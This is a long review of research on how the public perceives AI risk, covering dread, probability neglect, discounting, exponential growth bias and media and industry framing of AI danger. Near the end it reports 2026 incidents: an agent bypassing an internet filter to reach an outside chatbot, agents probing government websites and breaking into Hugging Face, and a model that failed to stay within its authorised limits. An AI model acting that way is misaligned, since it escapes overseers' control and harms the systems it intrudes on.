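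Researchers disagree about how much the approach explains. In Hussain and colleagues' data, the nine characteristics accounted for 82% of the variation in perceived risk, whereas *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that they leave most of it unexplained. Part of the conflict may arise because Hussain and colleagues predicted the average rating of each hazard, which hides differences between people. The characteristics could therefore explain why nuclear power generally seems riskier than bicycles without explaining why one person fears AI and her neighbour doesn't.

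A single rating for "artificial intelligence" also combines very different dangers. The table below uses the definitions of dread and the unknown to score six of them. These scores are rough judgements, not survey results. The last column comes from Brauner and colleagues' survey, in which the German public rated the personal risk from each danger within the next ten years on a scale from −100 to +100.

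| Danger | Dread | Unknown | Rated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | Very high: deadly, worldwide and involuntary | High: new, and experts disagree | 42 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | High: uncontrollable, possibly deadly | High: new, and experts disagree | 57 |
| Criminals misuse AI | Medium: involuntary, but seldom deadly | Medium: a familiar kind of harm, but victims may not notice the AI | 68 |
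| AI supervises private life | Medium: hard to avoid, but seldom deadly | Medium to high: hard to observe | 67 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | Low to medium: involuntary, but seldom deadly | High: victims may never find out | 38 |
| AI drives cars | Medium: can be deadly, but kills few at a time | Medium: new, but crashes are visible | 36 |

Dread doesn't explain how the public ranks AI dangers. If it did, the destruction of humanity would come first in these ratings, but it came well below crime and surveillance, probably because people thought it unlikely within ten years. Extinction also came last in ABC's poll. In experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, summarised by DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, people were more concerned about immediate harms. Dread could still raise the estimate for extinction above what it would otherwise be.

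Dread might even make people avoid the subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people partly because people dislike thinking about their own deaths. As campaigners, they have practical experience of which messages work, but people who aren't mobilised may still think the danger is large.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI scores high on the unknown. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that in 2024 and 2025 Americans gave AI scientists their lowest marks on unintended consequences. In 2025 the score was about half a point below that of scientists in general. A delay between cause and harm is one of the features that make a hazard seem unknown. If the unknown does raise perceived risk, delay should make long-term dangers seem larger,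 which may count against the popular claim.

### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. He thought strong emotions made this more common, and drew on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. In one of their experiments, students said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock or of losing $20. These were the median answers.

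| What students would pay to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |

As the probability rose 99-fold, the price rose 18-fold for the loss of money but by less than half for the shock. Students overreacted to a small chance of a shock, but also hardly reacted when it became almost certain.

If people neglect probability when they think about AI catastrophe, they may worry too much while it is very unlikely and then not worry much more if it becomes likely. Probability neglect could contribute to both halves of the popular claim, or to neither, depending on how the real risk changes. It affects how much people worry about a danger rather than how likely they think it is.

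No well-known experiment has given people different probabilities of an AI catastrophe and measured how their concern changed. The closest evidence comes from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which found no relationship between how likely people thought a development was within a decade and how risky they thought it was. This is weak evidence that people neglect probability, because an event can be very likely and harmless.

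Many people may not have a definite probability in mind. In the 2022 tournament's survey, the public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell sharply once people had seen examples of rare events and had to answer in odds. Lichtenstein and colleagues found a milder effect in the 1970s. People who learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year gave higher estimates for 34 of 41 causes of death than people who learned that electrocution killed 1,000. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the tournament's experts and superforecasters were less susceptible, but this was a personal opinion rather than a test result.

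### Are these judgements mistakes?

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic wrote that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes toward risk. Experts often measure risk by expected deaths. This counts every death equally, whether or not the person chose the danger, could control it or gained anything from it. Most people think these things matter. A skier may object to a chemical plant near her home even if she knows that skiing is more dangerous, because she chose to ski but had no say in the plant, and its profits go to somebody else.

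AI raises the same issues of control, fairness and consent. A few companies decide how quickly to build more capable systems, while people who never agreed to the risk would share the consequences. Pew found that most American adults don't expect AI to benefit them personally. Someone in that position could reasonably oppose a risk that an AI researcher accepts, even if the two of them agreed on its probability.

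Slovic also argued that a small accident can be an important signal. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but many people took it as evidence that the industry did not fully understand its reactors. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, but it showed that OpenAI had failed to keep its agents isolated. People who became more worried may have learned from the event rather than overreacted to a vivid story.

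This defence can justify people's concern and priorities, but not the probabilities they state. The students who thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes were wrong, whatever they valued. Likewise, concerns about fairness don't change the probability that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years. Sunstein worried that governments would act on such mistakes and spend money on frightening but tiny dangers when it could save more lives elsewhere. Slovic's approach can address this worry if people first hear accurate figures and then decide how much control and consent matter to them.

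Polls that measure only how concerned people are can't distinguish those who overestimate the danger from those who think no company has a right to impose even a very small risk. A pollster would have to ask respondents how likely they think the harm is by a given date and, separately, the highest probability they would accept.

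## Why can distant and growing dangers seem smaller than they are?

People may play down a distant danger because they care less about later harms, or because they think the harm is less likely than it is. Only the second is an underestimate, because the first is a preference rather than a belief about the danger. Psychologists have found several tendencies that make distant or growing dangers seem small. Some affect only preferences, and researchers have tested few of the tendencies on AI.

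### Temporal discounting

Most people would rather have money now than later, and would rather put off a loss. Economists call this temporal discounting. In a 1981 study, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. If people had discounted every year as steeply as the first, the last answer would have been about $2.5 million. They seem to care much more about the difference between now and next year than about the difference between nine years and ten.

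Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula, V = A/(1 + kD), to describe how people discount delayed gains and losses. A is the size of the gain or loss, D is the delay, k is how steeply the person discounts, and V is the weight the person gives the gain or loss now. If k is 0.2 per year, a harm of 100 units counts as 50 when it is five years away, 33 at ten years and 9 at fifty years.

People who discount like this can change their priorities as a date approaches, even if they learn nothing new. The table compares a harm of 100 units with a harm of 150 units that comes five years later.

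| Years until the smaller harm | Weight of the smaller harm | Weight of the larger, later harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 83 | 68 |

A government might therefore plan in 2026 to focus on the larger harm, expected in 2046, but abandon that plan by 2040 to deal with the smaller one, expected in 2041.

The discounting formula doesn't include probability, so discounting can't explain why someone gives a researcher a low estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. It could explain why she worries little about the catastrophe or gives it low priority. In practice, discounting can be hard to separate from doubt about whether something will happen. People may discount a payment due in ten years partly because they doubt it will come, and they may discount a future harm because somebody might prevent it. Someone who has already lowered her risk estimate for that reason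 shouldn't count the same doubt again when she decides how much the harm matters.

### Psychological distance

In their construal level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that involve socially distant people, or that may never happen. In one of their early experiments, people who imagined reading a science-fiction book next year tended to describe the purpose of reading it, such as broadening their horizons, while those who imagined reading it tomorrow tended to describe the steps, such as turning the pages.

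Distance can affect beliefs as well as feelings. In later experiments, Cheryl Wakslak and Trope found that people in an abstract frame of mind judged events to be less likely. An AI catastrophe in 2070 is remote in time and may never happen, so people might think of it abstractly and underestimate its probability. But films have given many people a concrete picture of it, which should have the opposite effect.

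*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether distant risks can be made to feel closer. In two experiments, one about science funding and the other about the cybersecurity of satellites, people used generative AI to imagine how a risk might play out in their own lives. The risks felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's description, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Although these gains in closeness were similar, support for the related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment was about the dangers of AI, and feeling closer to a risk is different from thinking it more probable.

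*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites research that attributes people's failure to act on climate change to both discounting and psychological distance. No well-known experiment has measured either effect in how people judge the danger of AI.

### Exponential growth

In a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, participants saw a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over successive years, and estimated its value five years later. The index grew about 2.7-fold each year, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Nine in ten participants gave less than half of that.

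People underestimate exponential growth, and *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes this error with a simple formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue the series as if the factor were αe^(βb), with α at or just above 1 and β usually below 0.2. For a quantity that doubles at each step, b is 0.69, so with α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue the series as if it grew by about 15% a step. Seeing more of the series did not help them, so several more years of charts of AI progress may not help either.

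Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extrapolated straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete rises from 1.5 hours to 3 hours in four months. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 192 hours in two more years, or nearly five working weeks. If it keeps adding 1.5 hours every four months, it will reach only 12 hours.

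Exponential growth bias can also produce a pattern like Amara's law. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess how many coronavirus cases their country had on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

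The table shows when the bias makes people expect too much early on. It continues the example of AI's task length, in hours, and adds two people who assume steady growth. Carl draws a straight line through the first two values. Dana knows the value for month 16, perhaps from a good expert forecast, and assumes steady progress before and after it.

| Months from start | Doubling every four months | Carl's estimate | Dana's estimate |
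|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 24 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 28 | 192 | 12 | 41 |

Carl never expects too much, while Dana expects too much at first and too little later, as Amara's law predicts. Exponential growth bias could therefore lead people to overestimate near-term risks and underestimate long-term ones, as is popularly claimed, but only if their medium-term expectations are about right.

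It doesn't explain the forecasts in LEAP very well. A straight line through the public's forecast for December 2026 would reach 8 hours in early 2029, but the public's median date was 2037. A straight line through the experts' December forecast would reach 8 hours in 2028, but their median date was 2030. Both groups seem to have expected growth to be slower than linear. They may have expected progress to slow down, or they may have answered the two questions without connecting them.

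### Why doubling can't last forever

Assuming that a quantity will double forever is also a mistake. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months for ten years, it would grow from 3 hours to 3.2 billion hours, or about 1.6 million working years. Real growth runs into limits. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that logistic models, which level off, may therefore suit the long run better. Underestimating exponential growth may be partly a sensible habit, because much of the fast growth people encounter levels off.

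A logistic curve rises toward a ceiling and reaches half of it at the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, it is almost identical to exponential growth, so you can't tell from early data which of the two a technology is following. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on task length and concluded that the midpoint had already passed. A quantity on a simple logistic curve can't double after the midpoint, because it is already above half its ceiling. Yet the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success went from 1.5 hours to just over 3 between April and May 2026, a few months after the paper was published. This is evidence against the paper's midpoint, but not against its main point that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

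*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, but doesn't test this. It also extrapolates a seven-month doubling time in task length to project AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. Even if the trend continues, that figure is misleading because it treats task length as a measure of capability. A person who can manage a year-long project isn't 2,000 times as capable as one who can manage an hour's work. Danger may not grow in proportion to task length either, particularly if defences improve.

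### Small risks that accumulate

In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) argued that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. The chance of a fatal accident on any one trip was about one in 3.5 million, and the chance of a disabling injury was about one in 100,000. Over 50 years of driving, or 40,000 trips, those chances rose to about 1% and 33%.

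Seventy-nine people, mostly students, saw either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Only 10% of the single-trip group expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. The experiment doesn't show that the figures alone caused these differences, because the single-trip group also read an argument that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read one that they were quite important.

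Slovic and colleagues also describe a game in which players managed a farm and could insure it against various hazards. Only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980. Each policy cost $500, and each risk had an expected loss of $495. Players seem to have treated a small enough probability as zero.

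A 0.1% annual risk of an AI disaster would be easy to ignore in the same way, although it adds up to almost 5% over fifty years. Each year without a disaster would also seem to reward people for taking no precautions, just as each safe trip seems to reward a driver for not wearing a seat belt. But the comparison is imperfect, because officials already know the accident rate from billions of trips. A driver therefore learns almost nothing about the risk from one more safe trip. Nobody knows the annual risk from AI, so a long run of safe years would be a reason to lower estimates of it.

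Not everyone underestimates accumulating risks. *Narrative visualizations* cites evidence that people underestimate them on average, but that the average may combine some people who underestimate them severely with others who slightly overestimate them. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, people's guesses of the risk of exposure to Covid-19 at gatherings of different sizes were too low by only 2.5 points on average, but many individuals guessed far too high or far too low.

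### Unrealistic optimism

In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, 258 American students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which 75% to 90% of drivers in various countries considered themselves better than average. Some of this optimism may be accurate, because if a few reckless drivers cause most accidents, most other drivers really are safer than average.

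In Pew's 2015 survey, the closest evidence on automation, Americans were more confident about their own jobs than about human work in general. This looks like unrealistic optimism, although a job can survive after machines take over many of its tasks.

Optimism of this kind might lead people to underestimate their own risk of losing a job or falling for a cloned voice. It can't explain a low estimate of the risk of human extinction, because nobody can expect extinction to happen only to other people.

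### Scale and human extinction

People often react to an enormous harm much as they do to a large one. In a 1993 study led by William Desvousges, people were willing to pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This insensitivity to scale affects how bad people think an outcome is, but not how likely they think it is.

Extinction is unusual in scale because it would also prevent everything that might have come later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills almost everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only extinction would rule out a recovery.

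Schubert and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The table shows the share who chose the last two, whom the researchers described as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

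| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people did not agree with Parfit unless they were told that the future would be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, which explains why asking about zebras or sterilisation changed the answers. In the American sample, however, the effect of sterilisation was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also conclude that people neglect the long-term consequences. A reminder of those consequences doubled the share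 who found extinction uniquely bad, though it told participants little they could not have worked out themselves. It may have made them think of the future for the first time, or it may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

People who care only about death and suffering aren't making an error when they conclude that extinction is only somewhat worse than near-extinction. People who work to reduce existential risk seem to have different values, since 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. None of these answers is about the probability of extinction.

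In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. A survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6%. On these figures, the public doesn't underestimate the danger compared with experts, although people's estimates can be far lower when they have to answer in odds instead of percentages.

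Americans gave extinction a lower priority than these estimates might suggest. Asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. A separate sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said extinction would need a 30% chance of happening this century to deserve first place.

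Coleman and colleagues then tried to make people more sensitive to scale. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority, and then asked the same about extinction. These participants required a median extinction probability of 9.5%, compared with 20% among other participants. But they gave extinction hardly any more priority over healthcare, education and other issues. A short course in weighing probabilities against stakes also failed to change priorities. So even if people underestimate a long-term risk, correcting their estimate may not change what they want governments to do about it.

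### Why remote catastrophes can also seem too likely

When people read that something has a small probability, they usually give it too much weight. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used people's choices between gambles to estimate that a 1% chance of a loss influences them about as much as a 4% chance should. The participants knew the chance was 1%, so they overreacted to it without overestimating it.

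This seems to conflict with the results on seat belts and farm insurance, but experience may partly explain the difference. People who learn about a rare danger by living with it seldom see it happen, so they tend to neglect it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* argues that differences in experience probably cause many disagreements between experts and laypeople. A doctor may have given a vaccine thousands of times, for example, while the patient has never had it. Slovic and colleagues thought one reason critics of nuclear power considered a catastrophic accident likely was that they had no first-hand experience of reactors running safely. People may likewise neglect the dangers of chatbots they use every day and give too much weight to dangers from superhuman machines, which they know only from descriptions.

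Detailed stories can raise estimates too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A step-by-step story of how AI destroys humanity could mislead readers in the same way, because each added step makes the story easier to believe but less likely to come true.

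People can also hold on to exaggerated estimates of distant danger because nothing tests them. Anyone who predicted that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections found out within a year or so whether they were right. But people who estimate the chance of AI ending humanity by 2100 may never learn whether their estimate was reasonable, whether they put it at 40% or 0.01%.

### Presentations that improve judgement

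The way researchers describe growth can change people's answers more than warning them about the bias does. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020), 459 Swiss students considered a disease with 974 cases, which would reach about a million in 30 days. They saw either the growth rate or the equivalent doubling time, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the time to reach a million.

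| Description of growth | Median estimate of cases after 30 days | Share who underestimated growth | Median time to reach a million cases | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every three days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

Knowing about exponential growth bias didn't protect the students from it. Asking "how long until" worked best, and the median answers were exactly right. For AI, this suggests describing progress in doubling times and asking when a system will manage a month-long task, instead of how long a task it will manage in 2029. But the public's 2037 forecast in LEAP already answered a "when" question, which is another reason to doubt that exponential growth bias explains the forecast.

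Working through the growth in stages also helps. In one experiment, Lammers and colleagues told all participants that cases doubled every three days and asked them to estimate the total after 15 days. Those who first made four intermediate estimates gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the total, and they were more supportive of social distancing. In another experiment, a three-sentence warning about the bias partly corrected it. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) found the bias just as strong among German students in November 2020, after months of pandemic news, but a simple lesson again reduced it.

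Logarithmic graphs, on which each doubling takes up the same height, brought some predictions close to the right answer in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* warns that they can also mislead when they don't suit the question. A reader might take a straight line on such a graph to mean slow growth. People extrapolate decline better than growth, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, so it might help to show how quickly the cost of a given AI ability is falling.

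*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) found that people took better account of differences in government spending when researchers converted the large figures into smaller numbers.

Listing the separate probabilities that make up a risk can make the whole risk seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes research in which people learned the overall chance of a harm, such as a 58% chance of infection from a flea bite, and then the smaller chance from each kind of flea. They judged the harm less likely than people who heard only the total did. A safety report that lists ten ways AI could cause a disaster, with a small probability beside each, might therefore worry readers less than one that gives only the total.

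## How do the news media and the AI industry portray AI danger?

Most news about AI isn't about danger. In one sample of nearly 43,000 articles from 27 countries, fewer than two in five mentioned any harm from AI, and fewer than one in thirty mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Alarming headlines about extinction tend to come in short bursts, often after a warning from someone who builds AI, and critics suspect that such warnings also serve as advertising.

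### Coverage before ChatGPT

The longest record comes from the New York Times. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of its articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to rate each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. In 1988, a common worry was that AI was making too little progress.

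Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled after the 1980s, and that fears about jobs also rose sharply. But loss of control came up only 231 times in 30 years, and they counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers labeling it saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

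British coverage of AI in 2018 was mostly about business. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of articles focused on new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government sources. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy.

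Leading American newspapers' coverage of AI was fairly sober just before ChatGPT was released. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles that the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to human existence.

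### The alarms of 2014 and 2023

In late 2014 Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. The press had discussed loss of control before then, as when the New York Times reported in 2009 on computer scientists debating whether to limit their own research. But Musk and Hawking's fame made the subject easier to report. In 2018 Musk still appeared in 12% of the British articles, though some of those may have been about Tesla's cars.

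Another wave of warnings came in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither document gave a probability or a date for a catastrophe.

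People disagree about how alarmist press coverage of AI has been. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions far outweighed utopian ones, and cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 that found many sensational headlines. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes calmer coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but they also reported uncertainty and power struggles. They seldom questioned the idea that AI would transform society whatever anyone did. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, thinks this sense of inevitability benefited technology companies.

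### Which harms recent coverage mentions

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms each article described. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles (38%). The table shows the six categories it identified most reliably. An article can count towards several categories.

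| Category | Examples | Share of articles that mention a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political manipulation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy breaches, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse images | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
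| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The smaller percentages are rough, because the model put about 15% of harms in a plainly wrong category when Allaham and colleagues checked it against human coders. The researchers also had to leave out paywalled articles, including much of the work of some leading newspapers.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often (9.1%) than left-leaning ones (6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that when discussing unsafe AI, right-leaning American outlets focused on systems powerful enough to wipe out humanity, while left-leaning ones focused on systems that fail or have weak safeguards.

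Newer studies cover narrower subjects. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) examined 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative, based on their headlines and subheadings. Business news is probably more positive about AI than other news is. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the New York Times and Wall Street Journal mostly discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy, which matches the largest category in the table.

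These counts favour the view in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that coverage tends to repeat the industry's claims, with killer robots a smaller part of it. Freethink could still be right about the headlines of early 2023. A few frightening front pages may also be easier to remember than hundreds of product announcements.

Nobody seems to have counted how many articles give a date or a probability for the harm they describe. The little evidence there is suggests that few do. A 2015 New York Times article called machines without morality the "more near-future fear" of Musk and Hawking, but the passage gave no timeframe. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identified three main debates: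 how to build AI, whether it is a tool or more like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. People can argue about all three without saying how likely a harm is or when it might happen.

### Sources and incentives

Reporters get much of their information about AI from the companies that sell it. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people the New York Times quoted in its AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The paper tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. Barakat works for a firm critical of the industry's power, and three months at one newspaper is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the British figures from 2018.

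An article's tone varies greatly with whom it quotes. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71% of articles quoting only people with a stake in the AI product were mainly positive, compared with 12% of articles quoting nobody with a stake. Articles quoting former employees were mostly negative. The choice of sources may not cause the difference in tone, because a reporter covering a launch will naturally call the company, while one covering a scandal may get no reply.

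Companies also supply some of the most frightening predictions. Reporters who rely on chief executives will hear that AI may cure diseases and that it may end the world, but they will hear less about tenants whom an algorithm wrongly rejected. Their coverage can therefore exaggerate both the benefits and the most extreme dangers while leaving out ordinary harms.

Editors also prefer stories that are new, dramatic and contested. The writer Matthew Hutson, quoted in Freethink, says people are more inclined to engage with threatening news. A resignation or a break-in is easier to turn into a story than a slow rise in dependence on chatbots, because it happens on a particular day and has a main character. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, journalism professor Marisa Porto says outlets rarely go back to check whether AI products worked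 as described. If outlets rarely check warnings either, readers will seldom learn which ones were wrong.

Part of the problem is a lack of resources. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British study, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. In *The AI stories we tell*, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes structural barriers to holding private AI companies accountable.

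Language that treats chatbots as people could make them seem more capable and more threatening than they are. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, finds that such language is noticeable but not dominant. Journalists sometimes use it to criticise a company or as shorthand.

### The news of September 2026

In September 2026 several alarming stories came out of the leading AI companies. Early in the month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman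 of OpenAI agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

Headlines made the agreement sound firmer than it was. ANI reported in its headline that Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace, and the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in its own that "top AI leaders" backed one. But Anthropic had committed only to admitting the independent evaluators, which doesn't require a company to slow down, and Altman had promised only to match that commitment.

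Outlets also gave different reasons for OpenAI's decision later that month to pause training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed an internet filter during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press gave a more alarming account, connecting the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

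These are only a few headlines, and none of the content analyses above extends to September 2026, but the timeframe of the warnings clearly differs from earlier waves. The 2023 statements gave no timeframe, whereas Paul Christiano and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger were now warning about the next decade or sooner. News stories were now presenting the possible end of humanity as a near-term risk.

### Are the industry's warnings hype?

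Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea to Meta, which attracts investors by claiming that its technology is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so someone who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating its sales pitch.

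Vinsel's idea is about critics, who may be sincere. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* goes further and suggests that people predict ruin when they have something to sell. A company that says its model might destroy the world also implies that the model is very powerful. Talk of extinction might also distract from harms the company is already causing, although the University of Zurich reports an experiment in which apocalyptic warnings did not make people less concerned about present harms.

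The warnings don't seem to work especially well as publicity. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by Carma, a firm that measures media coverage for clients, analyses 12,000 articles from 2025. Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, received 4% of the coverage of AI companies, compared with OpenAI's 22%, and its coverage was not much more favourable than its rivals'. But investors and governments may react differently from journalists.

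Many people who warn about AI danger have little to gain from doing so. Hawking had no AI product to sell, and Coxon gave up equity. Many AI researchers who don't run companies also take the risk of extinction seriously. The belief is too widespread to have been invented for marketing, even if marketers find it useful.

Companies' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but it had no commercial product then, so waiting cost it little. Shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was probably far more expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI may still have acted out of self-interest rather than concern for humanity, since its agents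 had already broken into Hugging Face, a US senator was investigating, and another incident could have ruined the company.

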